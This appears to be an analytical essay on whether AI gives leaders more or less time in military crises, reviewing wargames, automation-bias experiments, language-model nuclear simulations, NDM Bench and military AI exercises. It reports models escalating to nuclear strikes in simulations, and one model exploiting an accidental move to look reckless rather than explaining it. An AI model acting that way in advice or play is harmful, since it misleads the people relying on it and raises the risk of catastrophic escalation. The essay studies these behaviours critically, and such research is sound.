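A state can slow down its own systems without its rival's permission, which is the best reply to the objection about common authority. For example, it could program its drones to stop returning fire after a few exchanges and wait for an officer. A cascade needs reactions from both sides, so if one side's machines stop reacting, the other side's have less to react to. Similarly, in 2010 the futures exchange paused only its own market, and prices in a fund that tracked the same index began to recover soon afterward, though trading in the fund had not been paused.

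But the exchange had stopped both the buyers and the sellers of its contract. A state that pauses alone stops only its own forces, and the enemy's drones may be programmed to press an advantage rather than to answer fire. How much this matters depends on what the state could lose while it waits. It might lose some drones by holding fire for a few seconds, which it could accept if the alternative was a war that nobody chose. The same delay in defending a command center might be fatal. States with secure nuclear forces can therefore accept such pauses more easily than states that fear a disarming strike.

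A state also has to decide whether to tell its rival about a pause. If the pause is secret, the rival cannot rush to act before it or plan an attack around it. But the rival also has no reason to slow its own systems in return, and may think the sudden halt is preparation for a larger strike.

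## Experiments with people: wargames, AI advisers and trust

Leaders will gain from faster software only if they and their staffs know when to trust its output. They also have to judge what a rival's software might do. Researchers have studied both problems by placing officials, military officers and ordinary citizens in fictional crises.

### A rival whose AI is unknown

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a wargame that the Washington research institute ran as a randomized experiment in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the government of Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. Both nuclear powers had a second-strike capability. The organizers had scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis always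 got worse, but the players didn't know this.

CSIS randomly split the players into two groups, in separate rooms. Both received the same briefing, except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group got an estimate of what the AI could do, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it in making decisions.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 options, ranging from diplomacy to military moves. In the second, Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, and four of Green's military advisers died. In the third, Purple attacked across the region, hit Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In the second and third rounds, the players chose a military response, picked a part of Purple's military network to attack, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6.

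On most measures, CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups. They used a similar mix of diplomatic, economic and military tools in the first round, with similar force on average. Their choice of targets and ratings of nuclear risk did not differ significantly either. The exception was the conventional response in the third round, when players who had the estimate of Purple's AI chose limited strikes and players without it chose a stronger attack. The players without the estimate argued that escalating might end the crisis sooner, and they wanted to make up for what they did not know.

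Players in both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis. Those without the estimate favored more diplomacy, and some proposed moving ships and aircraft away from Purple. Those with it discussed attacking the systems that supported Purple's decisions, to keep Purple from retaliating at machine speed and give people a chance to respond. This could easily go wrong, because a government that loses those systems may think a larger attack is coming. CSIS warns against blinding a rival that might have an automatic system for retaliation. Some players also worried that if they cut Purple's communications, its software would keep giving advice based on old information.

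CSIS takes the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But both groups faced a rival with AI and differed only in what they knew about it, so the experiment can't show whether AI itself makes escalation more likely. CSIS lists adding a group with no AI among the improvements for future games.

The sample was also too small for the null results to mean much. Suppose not knowing about a rival's AI doubled the share of players who chose a military strike, from 30% to 60%. With about 15 players in each group, a standard test would miss this difference more than half the time. The players also discussed their choices with others in the room, so the experiment had fewer than 29 independent decisions.

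The one significant result could be a fluke. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If the intelligence estimate made no difference to any of them, and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would still look significant at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

Still, there was a hint of the same pattern in the first round, when 60% of responses from players without the estimate were of middling strength, compared with 36% in the other group. CSIS interprets the middling responses as attempts to probe what Purple could do. If the effect is real, secrecy about military AI could make a crisis more dangerous even if the AI works perfectly.

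### AI weapons under the players' control

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger wargame, in which 214 experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. The teams had to recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers designed the game to study how AI weapons might affect escalation, and also used it to compare people with language models.

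The researchers randomly varied whether the teams heard that the weapon was highly accurate and whether they heard that its crew was well trained. Neither had a significant effect on the recommendations. In the second half of the game, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice and that it had misfired, causing casualties among the militia. Some teams then faced a China that wanted to escalate and others a China that wanted to keep the status quo, and this difference did change their recommendations.

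This is weak evidence that advisers generally ignore how accurate an AI weapon is, which would be worrying if true. With about 24 teams in each condition, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. The teams also had orders from the president to put the lives of American service members first, which may have mattered more to them than the weapon's error rate.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes an earlier wargame. The players could set their military systems to different levels of autonomy, and they used these settings to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. This is some evidence that the cascades seen in markets could also happen between armed forces, though a single exploratory game isn't enough to estimate how likely they are.

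A commander who shows resolve by giving a weapon more autonomy also leaves people less time to stop it. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. A rival that tried to back down might therefore get no response from autonomous weapons.

### An adviser that people wanted to question

Most hopes for AI in a crisis involve software that advises leaders. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace where technology and regional experts worked through a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Chivvis and Kavanagh offered them an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

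The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system. They would not rely on its recommendations until they understood the reasons for them, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people around the table. The assistant gave them one more source of advice to discuss, and Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow decisions down.

They saw some benefit in this. An assistant could challenge leaders' assumptions or suggest options that nobody had considered. It could also counter people's tendency to fix on the first option they hear or the latest piece of news. All this takes time but might lead to a better decision. The danger is that the United States would lose the initiative and always be reacting to its opponent.

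They also worried about the opposite reaction, that people who thought the system was nearly infallible might stop arguing with it, especially when time was short. One expert compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The meeting might then be quick only because those who disagreed had kept quiet.

The time leaders spend questioning the software comes out of the time they have to decide, so a slower discussion does not mean they have more of it. In the earlier example of a regional war, AI gave leaders 18 hours to deliberate instead of 12. If they spend two of those hours asking how the software reached its conclusions, they still have four more hours for everything else than they would have had without AI. If they spend eight, they have two fewer. In a missile attack, leaders would have no time for such questions.

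Leaders can avoid much of this delay by asking their questions before a crisis. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that policymakers' training and earlier experience with a system could determine whether it helps or harms. But presidents and cabinet members, who most need that experience, may be the least likely to have it because they change often and have little time for exercises.

Other parts of the workshop dealt with misperception. When the experts heard that China had taken people out of part of its decision-making, they found its intentions very hard to judge, because they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen a given move. An aggressive act might be policy or a malfunction. The organizers also considered a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest. Even if leaders doubted the video or proved it false, they might still face public demands for a tougher response.

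Chivvis and Kavanagh expect AI to shift influence within the government too. The Defense Department has the money to build the most capable systems, and those systems may reflect its assumptions. A president who used one to get a second opinion on the Pentagon's advice might therefore get the same view again.

The workshop was a discussion, and no control group faced the same blockade without the assistant. The assistant was also imaginary, so it could not answer the experts' questions. A real one might have satisfied the experts in a few minutes, or its answers might have led to more questions.

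### Whether people follow bad advice

A warning crew has to decide much faster than a cabinet whether to believe its software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested a simple version of this problem on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger, who had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022.

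Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

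Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Response to AI advice in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated only for rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer to follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

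The figures in the first row look low because Kahn and colleagues appear to have divided by all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. The cadets' 3.9% is 20 cases out of 516, and 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them, would have had about 519 such rounds. The second row is more useful for judging what happens when software fails. By that measure, the cadets followed bad advice about one time in 12, and the public more than one time in six.

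The third row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from software even when the advice is good. They conclude that people in both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But they counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. If the 516 rounds include those in which a cadet had already given the correct answer, they may have counted some cadets who agreed with the AI as rejecting its advice. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

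The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. After Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this difference and for participants' age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's.

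The cadets seem to have paid more attention to how well tested the source of the advice was than to whether it was AI or a person, which made little difference. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Neither distinction made a significant difference for the public. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers.

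These results fit the theory in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people learn from experience how far to trust software. They don't show that training caused the difference, because West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were much more common. The experiment also didn't test whether people fail to act because the software raised no alarm, a type of automation bias that matters a great deal in missile warning.

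### What officers say they trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports his October 2023 survey of a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The military draws many of its future generals and admirals from these colleges. Each officer rated nine descriptions of an AI technology in a large war. The descriptions randomly combined features such as the technology's purpose and precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it.

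On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it was not fully autonomous. International regulation also increased their trust. Lushenko was interested in strategic decisions, but the officers rated a technology that the army had used in a war and learned how it had performed, while leaders in a crisis have to decide before they know how the technology performs.

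The officers' answers also seem inconsistent with the wargame of Lamparth and colleagues, where accuracy made no significant difference. People may value accuracy when comparing technologies in a survey but give it little attention in a crisis, when they have much else to think about. The wargame may also have been too small to detect the effect.

Other evidence suggests that experts are wary of AI in a crisis. For *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analyzed the intelligence than when people had. This caution would help in a false alarm by making a hasty attack less likely, but in a real attack leaders might ask human analysts to repeat the work and lose the time the software had saved.

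### Accidents and automated threats

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also described to the same experts an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. The experts thought retaliation was more deserved if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

This may be reasonable, since a government that fields an unreliable weapon bears some blame for what the weapon does. But it makes an accidental clash harder to defuse in the usual way, because a government that says "our system malfunctioned" to calm its rival may anger it further. Extra time to investigate would help less if the investigation confirmed that AI was responsible.

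Governments might also automate weapons to frighten a rival. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) starts from the familiar problem that carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would probably be suicidal. The threat may be more believable if a computer controls the launch, because the prospect of retaliation wouldn't stop it from launching. An automated launch system would take away a leader's chance to reconsider, much as Sazonov meant the smashed telephone to do in 1914, but its purpose would be to win the crisis.

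A partial precedent is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Such a system could in principle give leaders more time, because they would not have to fire on a doubtful warning to be sure of retaliating. Schwartz and Horowitz were interested in a more aggressive use of such a system, with no officer involved.

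One experiment used a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other NATO countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he would make the final decision himself, and in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack.

They ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and then on 117 members of parliament (MPs). The table shows how the automated threat changed people's answers compared with the ordinary one.

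| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for military action despite the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

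In the first sample, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary threat. The second experiment used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on support for military action was no longer significant.

The MPs' answers don't fit the theory well. The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39% in both versions, yet were less willing to act against the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify. Unlike the citizens, each MP saw both versions, which may have drawn attention to the difference. Schwartz and Horowitz later wrote in *Putting Armageddon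 on Autopilot* (2026) that automation made the threats more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but both effects appeared only in the first of the three experiments.

The scenario made the automated threat easy to believe, because British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have trouble proving that its system was on, and would also have to accept the danger that the first two groups noticed. If a warning system as faulty as the Soviet one of 1983 had controlled the launch, nobody in Petrov's position could have stopped it.

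### Nobody timed the decisions

None of these studies timed how long people took to decide with and without AI, so none directly tested whether AI would give leaders more time or less. Kahn and colleagues set time limits but did not report how quickly participants answered. Chivvis and Kavanagh describe a slower discussion without measuring it.

The studies also mostly concern uses of AI other than advising leaders. CSIS, like Schwartz and Horowitz, studied how people react to a rival's AI, while RAND and Lamparth and colleagues had players use AI in weapons. Kahn and colleagues did give people AI advice, but on a task closer to a radar operator's job than a president's.

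A direct test would give the same crisis to two sets of teams, one with an AI adviser and one without. Each team would have a fixed deadline, and the researchers would record when it finished its assessment and how long it then deliberated. In half of the games the attack would be a false alarm, so that a team could not do well just by being fast. Some of the AI advice would also have to be wrong, because otherwise a team that accepted all of it would look efficient.

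Such a test would be expensive. Suppose that teams without AI take an hour on average to finish their assessment, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and that AI saves ten minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 10)² ≈ 63 teams

in each group, or 126 in all. At the size of the teams in the study by Lamparth and colleagues, that is about 560 experts, more than two and a half times as many as they recruited. Researchers could manage with fewer if each team played several crises, some with the adviser and some without.

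Armed forces could collect some of this evidence in exercises they already run. CSIS wants the United States to expand its Global Information Dominance Exercises, which link military commands through AI-supported networks, to include civilian departments and allies. Organizers could record when each group received a warning, finished its assessment and made its decision, at little extra cost.

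## Simulations with language models as leaders and advisers

Wargames with experts are expensive, which is one reason they are usually small. Language models cost far less to run, so researchers have had them play leaders in fictional crises or asked them what a leader should do.

An early example was WarAgent, a 2023 simulation in which language models played the countries of the two world wars. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes a wargame with five models of the time. All five escalated in ways hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons.

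When a simulation re-enacts a real war, the model has already read about that war and may repeat what happened. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing Russia in July 1914 might likewise mobilize because it has read that Russia did. Invented crises reduce this problem, though a model may still recognize the type of crisis.

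### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

Every turn had three stages. The model first assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent's statements. It then predicted the opponent's next move. Last, it announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other until the next turn.

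The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. When a model chose an option at the nuclear end of the scale, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more violent one. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew that the change was an accident.

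In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached level 450, a limited nuclear strike, and in 16 at least one reached 850, a threat to destroy cities. Payne describes the 20 games as involving tactical nuclear use. This may slightly overstate the number, because two of the options above 450 are threats rather than attacks, and he mentions three cases in which a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

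All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a set of limited strikes in the other.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, the mildest of which was a symbolic gesture of restraint. The models did sometimes step back, though. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent moved to a less violent option about a quarter of the time. In 45 of about 650 choices, a model returned all its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne counts this as restoring the status quo rather than as a concession, but it would be a considerable retreat in a real crisis.

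### What the deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that the side with more territory would win.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
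| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Games in which a model played itself are not counted in the wins. Only GPT-5.2 changed much under a deadline. It reached the level of a nuclear strike in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. Those with deadlines included a regime facing overthrow and a state expecting a nuclear first strike, situations in which any leader might be more willing to use nuclear weapons. He mentions that GPT-5.2 had held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, before he enforced its deadline. This is the closest he comes to testing the deadline alone, but he gives no figures for it.

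The deadlines also never hurried the models, which went through the same three stages on the last turn as on the first, with as much room to reason. But a side that was behind on the last turn had no later turn in which to recover. In one final turn, GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear strike by arguing that the alternative was certain defeat. Its position was closer to that of the German planners in 1914 than to that of a president with six minutes to think. If the result carries over to people at all, it suggests that postponing a deadline could prevent a desperate act. It gives no evidence on whether a leader decides better with 17 minutes than with 13.

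### Whether the rules rewarded escalation

Uncrowned Guard's *AI Models Escalate to Nuclear Use in 95% of War Simulations* reports an objection from RAND researcher Edward Geist. Geist thought the scoring seemed to reward whichever side had a slight advantage when nuclear war broke out, which would encourage the models to escalate. He also questioned what it meant to "win" a game that ended in a strategic nuclear exchange.

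The rules support him, because each turn the side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. If one side launches a full-scale conventional assault, which counts as 80, and the other answers with all-out conventional war, at 100, the second side gains territory for a gap of 20. If it answers with a limited nuclear strike instead, at 450, the gap is 370, more than 18 times as large. Payne made some further adjustments, so the real gain may have been different, but the more violent answer clearly gained more. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for the dead. Only territory decided the outcome, unless one side surrendered or both launched an all-out attack.

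The models had no access to these numbers, but their inputs showed how territory shifted after each turn. Their instructions also discouraged concessions. In the alliance scenario, Payne told them that backing down would lead allies to defect, and in the first-strike scenario that success required decisive nuclear action. This makes it less surprising that none of them made a concession.

These rules rewarded escalation for every model, but some models were much readier to escalate than others. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond a hint that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns.

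League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a small experiment on the same question, in which two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a border dispute. The models could write any move instead of choosing from a list, and at first they set their own goals. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

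They ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the objective or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the objective and the choice of moves separately. That would cost little and seems the most useful next experiment in this field.

If the objective turns out to be the cause, that would be only mildly reassuring, because a government in a crisis has objectives and a staff officer who asks a model for options will usually state them. The third version is therefore closer to how an adviser would work than the first two.

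Models may also escalate because of the texts they were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, but express their doubts in private, so models aren't trained on them. In the 2024 wargame, the model that escalated most was GPT-4-Base, the only one of the five that had not been further trained using people's ratings of a model's answers. This suggests that the raw texts lean toward escalation and that later training partly corrects it, though one model is weak evidence.

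The simulations that Keay describes in his essay for RUSI ended less badly than Payne's. Nuclear strikes were usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage. Decisive victories were rare, whereas every one of Payne's games had a winner.

Nobody played Payne's games with people, so we can't know whether human players would have shown more restraint under the same rules. League and Dawson note that wargames in general push players toward action. The nearest comparison is the Taiwan wargame of Lamparth and colleagues, in which, according to Payne, language models were significantly more aggressive than the human experts. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models can only teach us about models, and that studying the human side of a nuclear crisis requires human players. They seem right about leaders, but how models behave still matters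 if leaders are going to take advice from them.

### How well the models read each other

Payne's games also offer some evidence on whether AI could correct false beliefs about a rival, because each model had to predict its opponent's next move. Claude came within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2 59% and Gemini 51%. Fifty points is a small error at the nuclear end of the scale, where neighboring options are often 100 or more apart, but it spans half of the conventional range.

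The worst errors are more worrying than the average ones. In 6% of Claude's predictions, 8% of Gemini's and 11% of GPT-5.2's, the opponent's move was at least 200 points more violent than predicted. Some of these errors came just before the end of a game. With one turn left after the current one, Claude was close to victory and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won.

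In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false warnings might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. GPT-5.2 had been restrained until then, so a forecast based on its record was bound to be wrong on the turn when it changed. Human analysts make this mistake too, as the Foreign Office did in July 1914 when it expected the crisis to pass.

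Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and made things worse. Opponents could not distinguish them from deliberate moves, and a model sometimes decided to benefit from looking reckless instead of explaining what had happened. The models were predicting other models trained on much the same texts, and a human leader may be harder to predict.

### Advice in multiple-choice form

*Introducing NDM Bench* (Scale AI, 2026) presents the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, a newer test that treats the models as advisers. Scale AI built it with CSIS and released it in December. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about crisis escalation, arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping their spread. Eight leading models gave about 380,000 answers, roughly 315 per model for each scenario, counting repeats and rewordings.

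The models differed most on how far to escalate. Given the same scenarios, some recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 23% of the time and others about 8%. Models that gave similar advice on escalation often disagreed about arms control, so a government could not choose an adviser based on only one kind of test.

Models also often gave different answers to the same question. When Scale AI asked them each escalation question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of questions on average. The figure ranged from 25% for the least consistent model to 72% for the most consistent.

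The average sounds worse than it is. If a model gave its usual answer with the same probability on every question, that probability would be about 84.5%, since

0.845⁵ ≈ 43%.

But even then, two officers who asked the same model the same question would get different answers more than a quarter of the time. A model's answers are probably consistent on some questions and nearly random on others, and an officer who asks only once can't tell which kind of question it was.

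Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that pressed for a nuclear strike never moved a model's rate by more than 8 points, and five of the eight models showed no statistically significant change.

Scale AI cautions that the gap between countries may reflect real differences in their situations, since a weak state that fears a disarming strike has more reason to use nuclear weapons early. The gap might also be a caricature that the models learned from their training data, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. If it is a false caricature, planners who use a model to play the adversary will expect nuclear use too often, the kind of misperception AI was supposed to correct, and may prepare to preempt it.

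The pattern also varies between tests. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarizes an earlier, broader foreign policy benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

Multiple-choice answers leave out much of what makes advice useful. A good adviser might say that the question is premature and that somebody should call the other government first, but a model can't recommend this if it isn't on the list. The list also affects how often models recommend each type of action. If two of five options are nuclear, a model that picks at random will recommend a nuclear option 40% of the time. Comparisons between models that saw the same list are therefore more informative than the rates alone.

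A model's multiple-choice answer does not show how strongly the model favors that option, what would change its answer, or whether it detected that a key fact was missing. In *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Jensen and Atalan worry about a tool that recommends a coercive option with unwarranted confidence. A test that records only the chosen option would not measure that confidence, or show whether the model keeps or changes its advice when an official objects.

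### Making a model less escalatory

Elbaum and Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, think alarm about escalation is premature because users can reduce escalation themselves. They reran the 2024 wargame, in which eight imaginary countries interact for 14 days, with a small model called Mistral-7B. They chose this model as a hard case because its developers had done little to train it not to give harmful answers.

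They lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. They also tried adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions. In separate additions, they summarized research on escalation, told the model to think about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking its adversaries, and told it to think about ways to de-escalate. They scored a peaceful step at −2 points and a nuclear one at up to 60.

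| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Think about goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

These are large effects for so little work. Nuclear actions disappeared when the model was told to think about de-escalation, though there had been only about six of them in ten games to begin with. Telling the model what scholars know about escalation had much less effect than telling it to reason about how to avoid escalation. Even the best versions escalated over the 14 days.

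Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, and only in a scenario that began peacefully. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that never recommends force would score very well in this game but would be a poor adviser to a country under attack. It is also a little worrying that fifty words can make a model much calmer, because other words might make it more aggressive. League and Dawson's third game suggests that a single objective might be enough. NDM Bench is somewhat reassuring, since sentences urging a nuclear strike had only a modest effect on its newer models.

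### From player to adviser

In Payne's games, a model's choices took effect automatically. People can question an adviser's recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, as the experts did with the imaginary assistant in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is about to let a chatbot launch missiles, and that he worries about models shaping how human strategists discuss a problem. His 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war.

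It does give some reason to ask what such advice would do to decision time. Take the earlier case of a missile from Russia with confusing data, where AI raised the president's time to decide from 13 minutes to 17. Suppose that the same software also recommends a response, and that when it wrongly recommends escalation, the president's advisers need 10 minutes to find the flaw and agree on something else. If this happens in a share *q* of crises, the average gain in minutes is

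4 − 10*q*.

With *q* at 8%, the lower rate in NDM Bench, the average gain is 3.2 minutes. At 23%, it is 1.7, and above 40% the software loses more time than it saves. The rates are only illustrative, because nobody has established that the nuclear options in the benchmark were wrong. The averages are misleading, since no president would experience them. In most crises the president would have 17 minutes, and in the rest only seven, six fewer than without AI. This assumes that somebody finds the flaw. If nobody does, the extra minutes are wasted, as they are when software confirms a false alarm.

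Even sound advice takes time to read. The models in Payne's simulations wrote about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or nearly 1,200 words per side each turn. A leader reading 250 words a minute would need almost five minutes to get through the reasoning behind a single move. A summary would be quicker to read but would leave things out.

The first-strike scenario shows how much could depend on the choice of model. Both sides appear to have been warned that the other was preparing a massive nuclear attack, so both warnings were in effect false at the start. Claude, playing against Gemini, noted significant gaps in the intelligence and began by pulling its forces back. In a different game, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn. An adviser that responded like Claude would have given a leader a good reason to use the remaining time to check the warning, while one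 that responded like Gemini would have told the leader that no time was left.

A staff can find out in peacetime where a model's answers are unstable by asking it the same question many times, which takes little effort. If the model gave five conflicting answers during a crisis, someone would have to decide which to pass on as the deadline approached.

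## Military systems in use: what was done with the time saved

Armed forces already use AI to look for threats, plan operations and choose targets. Several of these systems clearly save time, but often not for the leaders who have to decide.

### Days of warning and decisions in minutes

In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, who commanded NORAD and US Northern Command, ran the third Global Information Dominance Experiment (GIDE). All eleven US combatant commands took part. According to Breaking Defense, the scenario began with a confrontation with a major power, before any fighting, and tested what would happen if a supply route such as the Panama Canal closed.

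VanHerck explained the method to reporters in *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), using the example of a parking lot. Software counts the cars at a site over time and calculates the average. If the count moves outside limits set by the staff, the software alerts them, and they can point a satellite at the site for a closer look. A person then judges whether the change matters. Existing sensors already collected the data, but analysts had been getting to much of it late or not at all.

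He said the tools gave days of warning, rather than minutes or hours. Defense One's *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* covered the same briefing and reported that AI had sometimes cut the commander's decision cycle from days to minutes. The two claims suggest that leaders would have longer to decide but would decide much faster.

The transcript mostly clarifies what VanHerck meant when he spoke of minutes. He was describing how soon someone looked at a satellite image, or how long it took to count the aircraft on a ramp, which are both part of detection and assessment. He did not say that any commander had made a decision in minutes.

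The time gained from earlier alerts and faster assessments adds up. Suppose a rival will be ready to attack in ten days. Without the tools, analysts notice the preparations on day five and take two days to assess them, which leaves leaders three days. With the tools, analysts notice the preparations on day two and assess them within the hour, which leaves almost eight. Three of the extra days come from the earlier alert and almost two from the faster assessment.

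*New Tools to Create Time and Information* (VanHerck, 2021) describes the test that gives the best evidence for the early alert. After the second experiment, VanHerck's staff ran the data available during a recent world crisis through the software. They concluded that the tools would have produced usable information two to three days sooner than the usual methods. To limit the effect of hindsight, they fed in whatever data they had instead of selecting it.

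That precaution helps with only half of the problem. VanHerck didn't name the crisis or give the number of false alerts. Suppose the software watches 500 sites, and each is unusual one day in a hundred. It would raise five alerts a day on average, or 15 over three days of extra warning. Someone who knows how the crisis turned out can pick the right one immediately, but an analyst at the time would have had to work through them all. In the second experiment, the software also detected a build-up of aircraft at a rival's base, but the staff had prepared it with historical data on the same kind of build-up.

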